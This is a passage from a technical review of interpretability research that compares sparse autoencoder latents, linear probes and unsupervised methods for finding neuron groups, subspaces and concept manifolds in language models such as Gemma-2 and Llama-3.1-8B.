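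One cause of missed cases is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several latents. In an SAE for the model's first layer, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A detector that used only the lower-case latent would miss "LIFT". Splitting is fairly easy to repair by using both latents, which gave a probe a much higher F1 than using one. Chanin and colleagues identify splits by looking for this kind of jump in F1 as k, the number of latents the probe uses, increases.

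Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of that word was active instead.

Training produces this gap because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1. If we ignore everything else about the words, the vector for "sun" is s and the vector for "short" is s + t.

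| | Activities on "short" | Sum of activities | Latent A on "sun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes s, B writes t | A = 1, B = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A writes s, B writes (s + t)/√2 | A = 0, B = 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but the one in the second row has a smaller penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. Latent A has a negative weight on t, which keeps it inactive on "short". Its score is x · (s − t), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The information is still in the activation vector, since a linear probe with weights s scores 1 on both words.

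Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small SAE trained on artificial data. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. When the two were independent, the SAE learned a clean latent for each. When the rarer feature occurred only together with the more common one, the latent for the more common feature did not activate when both were present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature implies another in this way. Many concepts are related like this. For example, every poodle is a dog.

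The "short" latent did carry part of the "starts with S" signal that Gemma used to answer. Setting the latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S as the answer. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

Changing an SAE's sparsity mostly trades precision against recall. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched a linear probe on the original vectors.

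A detector may need a great many absorbing latents to cover the tokens that the main latent misses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Most absorbing latents responded to a single word or stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for about 1 per cent of the tokens that the main latent missed, and together they accounted for 50 to 71 per cent.

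Zhang and colleagues also found that in Top-K SAEs the main latent usually had a positive score on the missed tokens, but other latents scored higher. A detector that uses the scores from before the Top-K step might therefore detect the concept on many of these tokens, at the risk of more false positives.

### One latent against a whole subpopulation

Wu and colleagues compared population averaging with an SAE for LLaMA-3 released by the research group EleutherAI. For "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", they took the most active concept-related latents, set a threshold for each on the training passage, and applied it to the test passage. Population averaging did better overall, but they only plotted the results by layer and did not give a single number for the size of the advantage.

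On these passages, a detector fitted to many neurons beat individual latents chosen for being active. This doesn't show that population averaging extracts more from the activation vector than an SAE can. A chunk stores a separate mean for each neuron in its subpopulation, up to 4,096 in all, and every mean is estimated from labelled examples. For a latent, the labelled examples are used only to select it and set its threshold. Its weights also cover the whole vector, but they were trained to reconstruct activations in general rather than to recognise a particular concept such as cheese.

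Choosing latents by how active they are is also a weak rule for this text. The whole training passage is about cheesecake, so a latent for desserts could be very active on "cheese" and just as active on the words around it. Ranking latents by how well they separate "cheese" from the other tokens would have been a fairer test of the dictionary. Feature splitting could also have hurt the SAE, because the passage contains both "Cheese" at the start of sentences and "cheese" in the middle, and different latents may respond to each.

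A better baseline would be a group of latents with weights fitted to the same labels, which could combine the pieces of a split concept and some of the absorbing latents. Another would be a linear probe, or difference in means, on the original activation vectors. The word "cheese" occurs only about 14 times on its own in the training passage, so a probe would need strong regularisation. If one of these simple detectors matched population averaging, the advantage of population averaging over the SAE would come mainly from fitting many neurons to labelled examples, rather than from the rule that keeps only steady neurons.

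### Tests on hundreds of concepts

*AxBench* (2025) provides part of this comparison on a much larger scale. It tests the detection of 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. To make detection harder, some of the texts without the concept use words associated with it in another sense. Each method scores every token, and a text's score is its highest token score. The table gives the average AUROC.

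| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by training score | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts only | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

Latents chosen by training score average 0.917, while latents chosen by label from the same dictionaries average 0.695. Difference in means averages 0.942, only slightly higher than the latents chosen by training score.

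For the smaller model, *AxBench* used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to read the instruction-tuned version, whose activity may differ. This mismatch could have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, but it can't explain the poor results of latents chosen by label, which did even worse on the 9B model, where the SAEs and the model matched. Poor descriptions are a more likely cause. Each concept came from the chosen latent's own description, so an accurate description should have made the latent a good detector.

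The detector in the word-counts row does about as well as the best SAE latent, even though it doesn't use the model's activity. Many of the concepts must therefore be recognisable from vocabulary alone, so the benchmark is less informative about concepts that depend on meaning or context.

A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), supports the suspicion about descriptions. It reports that latents labeled by a different method perform as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a light form of fine-tuning. This result is for steering (changing the model's output), which *AxBench* scores separately from detection, but it shows that at least some of the SAEs' bad reputation came from the latents' labels.

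In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested groups of latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and passed them through Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained an L1 probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

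Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each task, then measured how test results changed when SAE probes were added to the ordinary methods. They did this because comparing the best test results from each side would favor whichever side had more attempts. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding options can make results worse because one of them may do well on the validation data by luck.

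The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions, where a shortlist of meaningful directions might keep a probe from fitting noise. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes had the best validation scores on up to 40 tasks in these conditions, but adding them to the available probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. The researchers also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression when up to half of the examples had wrong labels, and again found no advantage.

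SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar text, in eight tasks with altered test examples such as text in another language. The latent descriptions helped explain one failure. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living room latent raised the AUROC on the altered text by 0.024. But a probe for politicians needed all eight of its latents, so pruning is not a general solution.

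This is the strongest evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labels are available, because it covers many tasks and lets the SAE use a group of latents. However, nearly all the tests use only the last token, whereas a chunk for "cheese" is read at the word itself, and the SAEs date from 2024. Better SAEs could narrow the gap, but they would still have to beat a probe that uses the full vector from which the latents are computed.

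### Are latents cleaner than neurons?

An SAE can provide better individual units than the model's own neurons even when it performs worse than a probe. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE latents with neurons (here, residual-stream coordinates) near the end of Gemma-2-2B. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activity, then measured how much the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the listed neurons appeared in all four lists, compared with about 18 per cent of the listed latents from an SAE with 16,000 latents.

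A shared unit can still be informative if its activity takes different values for different concepts, as the earlier study of activity bands argued. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions. For a unit and k concepts, their score is

separability = √((H(mixture) − average H(concept)) / log₂ k)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The mixture pools the unit's activity on all the concepts in equal shares. The score is 0 if the activity has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table gives the average over all units in a layer.

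| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Article categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The latents score higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE does better than the smaller one. But the calculation favours sparse units, because a unit automatically scores 1 if all its activity comes from a single concept. A latent that fires on only one token in the whole dataset gets this score, although it would be useless as a detector because it would miss every other instance of its concept. Residual-stream coordinates never benefit from the rule, since they have some value on every token. Suppose 30 per cent of latents score 1 this way and the rest average 0.4, little more than the neurons. The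 overall score would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58. This effect could explain much of the reported gain, as well as the tendency of sparser SAEs to score higher.

The concept-erasure experiments suggest that some of the improvement is real. Fereidouni and colleagues reduced each activity according to the probability that it came from the target concept. In 38 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, this removed the target more selectively when applied to latents than to neurons. When they set whole units to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40.

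Measures of SAE quality also need a baseline because an SAE can score well even when its directions barely move from their random starting values during training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes such SAEs scoring close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, subtracts the score of an untrained SAE because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches. It found that single latents matched human concepts poorly in some models at every dictionary size, and that groups of latents matched them better.

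### What intersections of latents can detect

Zhang and colleagues provide a theory of when a group is necessary. They treat a concept as a set of activation vectors, and a group of latents as the set of vectors on which all of those latents are active. The group's region is therefore the intersection of the latents' own regions. They define three levels of success:

- **Detection** means that the region covers the concept, apart from cases with zero probability. The true positive rate is 100 per cent, but the false positive rate can be anything.
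- **Separation** means that the region also excludes every vector in the data that lacks the concept, so the false positive rate is zero.
- **Approximation** applies the same test to all possible vectors, including ones unlike any in the data, and allows a total error of at most ε. It asks whether the region fits the concept tightly enough to reject unfamiliar activity.

The conditions for separation use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

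A single ReLU latent can separate a concept only if the convex hull of the vectors with the concept does not touch the convex hull of the vectors without it. This is because the latent's boundary is flat, and a half-space that contains some points also contains everything between them. The condition for several latents is much weaker. The concept's hull must not contain any vector without the concept, or any point that such vectors come arbitrarily close to, but it can lie inside the hull of those vectors.

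For example, suppose the concept is at the point (0, 0) and other text is at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The convex hull of the other points is a diamond with the concept at its center, so no single latent can separate the concept from them. Four latents together can, if one is active where x < 1, another where x > −1, a third where y < 1 and the fourth where y > −1. Each latent is active on the concept and three of the other four points, so it would look polysemantic on its own, but only the concept activates all four latents.

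Suppose the concept occupies (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with another word at (0, 0). The other word lies on the line segment between the concept's two points, which is the concept's hull, so no intersection of latents can separate them, however many latents it uses. The preposition "in" would have this problem if the model represented its uses for places and dates on opposite sides of some other word.

Splitting calls for a detector that accepts a token when either of two latents is active, but the theory covers only intersections. No token begins with both "l" and "L", so the intersection of those two latents is empty, although together they cover the letter. A probe on the latents can implement either a union or an intersection. If each latent's activity is 0 or 1, a threshold of 1 on their sum accepts a token when either latent is active, and a threshold of 2 requires both.

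The theorems also assume that the latents can have any weights, so they don't guarantee that training will find suitable ones. The condition for a single latent is easy to meet on small samples. In 4,096 dimensions, one half-space can split up to 4,097 points in any way unless they have a special arrangement. The theorems therefore matter for the full range of text with and without a concept, and perfectly separating a few hundred labelled vectors is little evidence that a latent can separate that full range.

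Combining latents greatly increases the number of concepts that a dictionary could distinguish. With d latents and at most m of them per concept, the number of concepts that can each have their own set is at most

C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, m)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j latents from d. A dictionary of 1,000 latents can name at most 1,000 concepts if each uses one latent. If pairs are also allowed, there are 499,500 more, for a total of 500,500. Put the other way round, a million concepts need a million latents used singly but only 1,414 if pairs are allowed. These are upper limits. Two latents that are never active together form a pair that detects nothing, and different pairs may pick out the same tokens.

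Zhang and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial data, image embeddings and text embeddings. They ranked the latents by F1 for a concept and intersected the highest-ranked ones. The table shows some of the larger improvements.

| Concept | Type of SAE | F1, one latent | F1, several latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| The same cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 (three) |
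| Photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five) |
| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three) |

The benefit of combining latents depends heavily on the SAE's sparsity. In very sparse SAEs, adding latents usually lowered F1, because each latent covered a different part of the concept and few examples activated all of them. In denser SAEs, each latent covered most of the concept but also many examples outside it, so requiring all of them to activate removed false positives. For 13 of the 15 image and text concepts, the best ReLU result used more than one latent.

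However, for 12 of the 15 concepts, the best result from either design came from a single Top-K latent. Competition between latents may explain this, because a Top-K latent is active only where fewer than K others have higher pre-activations. Its active region therefore already has boundaries that would take several latents to reproduce in a ReLU SAE. This means that a good single-latent detector in a Top-K SAE may depend on the whole dictionary.

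The results from Gemma-2-2B are less encouraging. For each letter and SAE, Zhang and colleagues took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. Its region approximately matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like a "b" near the start of a token. A rule for this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Latents often track something close to the intended concept, and the difference may only show up when the test text is broad enough.

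### Searching without labels

SAEs are most useful when researchers have no labelled examples or don't know which concept to look for. A researcher can check which latents are active on a puzzling passage, read their descriptions, and guess what the model has detected.

The relations between latents can also suggest concepts. Zhang and colleagues paired each latent with the most selective other latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. When the broader latent was active on less than 1 per cent of all tokens, it represented a more general category in 70 per cent of pairs. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. They built this hierarchy without labels, but 87 per cent of latents fell under a broader one that was too general to be informative. Intersections of latents suggested other candidate concepts. Tokens that activated both a latent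 for forms of "add" and a latent for sorting verbs were mostly "add", "insert" and "delete". Some other intersections had no apparent meaning, even though their latents were active together 18 times as often as expected.

Anything found by exploring SAE latents is still a guess until someone tests it on labelled text, and the labels needed for that test are enough to try a probe as well. The advantage of SAEs in exploration may also be smaller than it seems. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets, but they got similar results from simple methods without an SAE.

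A model may have a concept even if the SAE has no suitable latent for it. In the study of image SAEs, no latent represented birds with purple underparts, because very few of the photographs showed such birds. A concept that is rare in an SAE's training data may never get a latent, even if a probe trained on a few dozen well-chosen examples could detect it.

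## Finding neuron groups and subspaces without labels

Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without labels, but they assume that each concept has its own direction. Other methods assume that a concept is a recurring pattern across a whole layer, a small set of neurons that are active together, a subspace of several dimensions, or a set of neurons that push the model towards the same predictions. Each method can only find the kind of group it assumes, so a few convincing examples are weak evidence that the model uses a group. Some of these methods have been tested much more rigorously than others.

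### Recurring patterns

As an alternative to population averaging, Wu and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels, unsupervised chunk discovery. It takes the activation vectors from one layer and learns K patterns, each with one number per coordinate of the residual stream. Training adjusts the patterns to maximise

average over all vectors of (cosine similarity to the closest pattern)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Suppose four activation vectors in a plane point at 10, 20, 80 and 90 degrees. The best single pattern points at 50 degrees, and its average similarity to the four vectors is 0.82. With two patterns, at 15 and 85 degrees, every vector is within 5 degrees of one of them, and the average similarity to the nearer pattern is 0.996.

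Unsupervised chunk discovery is therefore a form of clustering that puts each token in exactly one cluster. An SAE can describe the word "cheese" in a French question as a sum of latents for cheese, French and questions, but chunk discovery would need a separate pattern for that combination.

Wu and colleagues trained 2,000 patterns for each layer of LLaMA-3-8B on sentences from Jane Austen's novel *Emma*. In the tenth layer, a vector's similarity to its closest pattern was typically about 0.5. The square of the similarity is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the pattern, so even the closest pattern typically accounts for only about a quarter of that squared length.

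To find out what the patterns represent, the researchers used an automatic tagger to label each word's part of speech, then looked for the pattern that correlated best with each tag. Some correlations were very strong, especially for possessives, and they peaked in the earlier layers. Possessives are an easy case, though, because English usually marks them with "'s". A pattern that only detected that token would match the tag almost perfectly without representing any grammar. Nouns would be a better test, since no single token accounts for many of them.

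The researchers also varied K from 500 to 8,000 in three layers and found that more patterns did not consistently improve the fit. A larger dictionary can in principle fit its training data at least as well as a smaller one, so training probably failed to use the extra patterns well. One possible cause is that training adjusts only the pattern closest to each vector, so a pattern that is never the closest never changes.

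### Neurons that are active together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for small sets of MLP neurons that are active on the same tokens. Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), starts with a table A that has one row for each neuron in an MLP layer and one column for each token. It approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

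A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a list of weights on the neurons. Each column of Y gives the amount of every feature in one token. These amounts must be zero or positive, which tends to produce features that look like recognisable parts. The algorithm updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the total squared error. In each feature, it keeps only a fixed percentage of the weights, choosing the largest. Each feature therefore has a small group of neurons, and Y shows which tokens contain it.

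Groups can share neurons. The features for different weekdays, for example, had a core set of neurons in common, plus others exclusive to each day. Suppose neuron 1 is active for every weekday, neuron 2 only for Monday and neuron 3 only for Friday, so the Monday feature is (1, 1, 0) and the Friday feature is (1, 0, 1). If a token's activity is (1, 0, 1), the best fit is one unit of the Friday feature and none of the Monday feature. But the cosine similarity between this activity and the Monday feature is still 0.5, because of the shared neuron. A Monday detector based on similarity might therefore accept this token, while one that uses the fitted amounts can reject it. The fitted amounts take more computation, because all the features have to be fitted together for every new token.

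Shafran, Geiger and Geva first released the work in 2025 as *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. For each feature, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the texts that contained most of it and described what they had in common. The researchers then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. They scored each sentence by the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activity at any token, and calculated

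concept detection score = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than 75 per cent of the features had a positive score. About half would if the descriptions were unrelated to the features, so most of the groups seem to track something. But a positive score only means that the two averages are in the right order. Averages of 0.33 and 0.30 give a positive score even if the values for individual sentences overlap almost completely.

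SNMF features generally matched or beat latents from public SAEs on this test, and they beat latents from SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. Shafran and colleagues expect these small SAEs would improve with more tuning. They also suggest that part of SNMF's advantage may come from Y, which makes it easy to find good examples for the descriptions. If so, the neuron groups might have better descriptions without being better at detecting concepts.

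The researchers amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. SNMF features steered the text towards their concepts better than SAE latents or difference in means did. This is good evidence that the groups affect the model's output. But the comparison with difference in means tested only steering, so it doesn't show whether the groups would detect a concept as well as a direction fitted to labelled examples.

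### Subspaces that vary independently

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides the whole residual stream into subspaces. Huang and Hahn assume that a model stores variables, such as the previous word or the subject of the sentence, and that each variable has one value at a time. If the previous word is "the", it cannot also be "under", so the directions for these two values can overlap without much confusion. Different variables have values at the same time, so storing them in perpendicular subspaces helps keep them distinct.

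Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the coordinates and divides them into blocks. Within each block, it finds the distance from every activation vector to its nearest neighbour. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise these distances.

For example, suppose a layer stores two variables, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and 100 tokens cover every combination once. Along either variable's axis, ten tokens share each of the ten positions, so the distance from any token to its nearest neighbour is zero. If we rotate the axes by 30 degrees, all 100 tokens have different positions along each axis, so every distance is greater than zero. Minimising these distances can therefore recover the original variables.

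A separate procedure sets the number and sizes of the subspaces. Training starts with many small subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, stays above a threshold. On artificial data with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two correct subspaces almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn tested it on GPT-2 Small using two tasks for which earlier research had worked out where the model keeps certain information. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous token, then copied the resulting values of one subspace at a time into the original run. If one subspace holds that information, copying its values should produce nearly all the effect on the output. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is equal across subspaces and close to 1 when a single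 subspace accounts for it. The table averages the results over five pieces of information.

| How the subspaces were chosen | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Principal components, largest variance in smallest subspace | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

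Clusters of SAE latents do as well as the new method on the raw effect. The difference appears after correcting for size. This correction is reasonable because a large subspace can have a large effect just by containing more of the activity. Huang and Hahn consider any score above 0.6 satisfactory. But they chose the method's settings by its results on these same tests, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

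They interpreted each subspace by searching about a million activations for ones that were similar within it. For the token "a" in one passage, four subspaces of the same layer separately represented the token itself, the word before it ("under"), its position in the text (about 118) and the topic (licences and permission). They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on prompts containing the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. One subspace mainly affected whether the model answered "Physics" from memory, and another whether it copied "Literature" from the prompt.

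A detector can look for a concept within a subspace of this kind. A subspace for the previous word covers every possible previous word, so a detector for "under" still has to pick out a region inside it. The subspaces are also fairly coarse because the search starts with at least 32 dimensions in each. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that a variable with few values, such as sentiment, may occupy far fewer.

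### Concepts that form curves

Some variables, such as years, temperatures and days of the week, have values with a natural order. A model can represent these values along a curve or surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found many examples in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they gradually moved the model's activity from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", its predictions also changed smoothly.

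A manifold can be hard to detect with one direction. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. A direction that points at Monday gives a score of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and −0.90 for Thursday. Any other direction in the plane also gives some days negative scores, so none can detect weekdays in general. The length of a vector's projection onto the plane is 1 for every day and detects them all. (In a real model, the days may also share a direction outside this plane, which a linear probe could use.)

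An SAE could represent such a circle compactly, with a small fixed group of latents that covers its subspace. It could also divide the circle into sections with a separate latent for each, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. Dilution is between these two, with many overlapping latents covering the circle and no small group being enough. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, for example, some followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these latents would be unlikely to recognise the manifold.

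Latents that each capture part of the same structure can be regrouped after training. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for all the others. A positive link means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative link means that they tend not to be, as with latents for different sections of the same curve. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The common method of grouping latents by comparing their directions failed to separate three known manifolds. The researchers still describe regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

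Block-sparse featurizers build the groups into training instead. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide an SAE's dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. For every activation vector, the encoder produces a short list of coordinates z for each block, and

block activity = √(sum of the squared coordinates in z)

In two of the three designs, only the k most active blocks stay on. The third shrinks every block's activity and switches off the weak blocks. An active block's coordinates can all be non-zero, with either sign. The block's activity shows whether its concept is present, and the coordinates show which version, such as Monday or Thursday. In one design, the activity is proportional to the length of the vector's projection onto the block's subspace, so it resembles the subspace rule described earlier, but without dividing by the vector's total length.

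Fel and colleagues tested the designs on artificial data made by adding together points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The best-matching block reproduced 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. The test favours block-sparse featurizers because the data have exactly the structure they assume.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found a smaller advantage for blocks in a separate test with 128 artificial concepts. Blocks recovered 77 per cent of the variance, compared with 36 per cent for single SAE latents and up to 65 per cent for regrouped latents. When some concepts tended to occur together, blocks still recovered 77 per cent, but the best regrouped latents fell to 59 per cent. Much like SAEs, the method split some manifolds between two blocks, even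 when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

The real models in both studies process images. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, reports that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions, and that blocks that could use 16 dimensions rarely used more than four. In an older vision model, neurons that had seemed to detect curves at particular angles turned out to read from one continuous manifold of angles. But Jerpelea and Ananthram found that in vision models, too, most features were split among several blocks.

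Results from language models have been less encouraging. Earlier experiments used group SAEs, which penalise the sum of the groups' activities and so favour latents that are active together. On artificial data with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, pairs of latents settled in the plane of a circle, but several pairs often settled in the same plane. In GPT-2, grouped latents tended to have related meanings, and reconstruction improved slightly over a basic SAE, but the group SAE still needed many latents to cover the days of the week or the months. Versions with a top-k rule, similar to the one in two of the block-sparse designs, did worse. It was also hard to tell whether a group represented one two-dimensional concept or two concepts that often occur together. Block sparsity is promising, but there will be little evidence for it in language models until someone repeats the vision experiments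 on text.

### Neurons that affect the same predictions

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons by their effect on what the model predicts. Arora and colleagues had found small circuits of MLP neurons for tasks chosen in advance. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing tasks first, using ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

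At the last token of each prompt, they give every neuron a score:

attribution = |activity × slope of log p(top prediction) with respect to the activity|

Each neuron's score estimates how much the log probability of the model's most likely next token would change if the neuron's activity were zero. The method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. In a check on arithmetic prompts, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included between 61 and 93 per cent of the arithmetic neurons that an earlier study had identified there.

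The next step links neurons that often appear on the list together. Raw counts would favour neurons that are on the list very often, so a z-score compares each pair's count with the number expected by chance. If two neurons are on the list for 10,000 and 20,000 of the ten million prompts, they should appear together on about 20 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A count of 60 therefore gives a z-score of about 9. If each neuron is on the list for a million prompts, they should appear together on 100,000 by chance, and a count of 100,300 gives a z-score of about 1. Shilov and colleagues keep links with a z-score of at least 8 and a count of at least 5.

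The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, then divides the linked neurons into communities. A resolution setting controls how strong the average link between two groups must be for them to merge, so a higher setting gives smaller communities. The researchers combine the results from six resolution settings, set aside 17 neurons that are active almost regardless of the prompt, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.

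They test each candidate on a further ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring how far the model's predictions move. Zero is a more natural choice here than in the residual stream, because an MLP neuron at zero adds nothing to the stream. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities do not change and grows as they diverge. For some set of the layers that contain its neurons, a community must pass three tests on the same prompt:

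- **Necessity:** setting the community to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-active ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting the community to zero as well gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

Without the last test, any community would look sufficient in layers that the prediction does not depend on.

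One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential". Without these six neurons, it predicts "crucial". The table gives the results for 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that end in "an".

| MLP neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
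| The six in the community | 4.99 |
| All except four always-active neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-active neurons | 0.053 |

Setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect on most prompts. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, so the model's predictions after "an" depend little on over 99.9 per cent of them. Removing only the six identified neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons. The other neurons may favour words that start with consonants, an effect the six normally outweigh.

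Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, keeping the other MLP neurons in those layers at zero. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six and 0.06 with all of them. The strongest neuron alone lowered it to 0.68, and adding one particular neuron lowered it further to 0.07. Removing any one of the six, including the strongest, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the strongest two raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

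The researchers call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace each other. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group. Other communities depend more on single neurons. In one that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Altogether, the communities partly explain the model's predictions on 10.3 per cent of the test prompts. The explanation is partial because a prompt counts if one community passes all three tests in at least one layer, while the rest of the model works normally. The figure falls to 8.7 per cent if the same community must do so in at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent for 12 layers. Communities of at most 16 neurons are enough for 6.7 per cent of prompts.

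Chance accounts for some of this. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9 per cent of test prompts, while communities with their neurons shuffled within each layer explained 2.9 per cent. The gap shows that the grouping matters, but a community that passes the tests on only a few prompts may have done so by chance.

The other 90 per cent of prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups. The search covers only the final token, so it cannot find groups that work across several positions. At each resolution, it also assigns every neuron to a single community, although neurons can have several roles. An automatic classification suggests that about 42 per cent of the communities complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20 per cent mostly adjust the probability of particular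 tokens. Communities for a topic, such as football, make up 9 per cent. Most communities are therefore closer to patterns of word choice than to concepts one might want to detect.

### From a group to a detector

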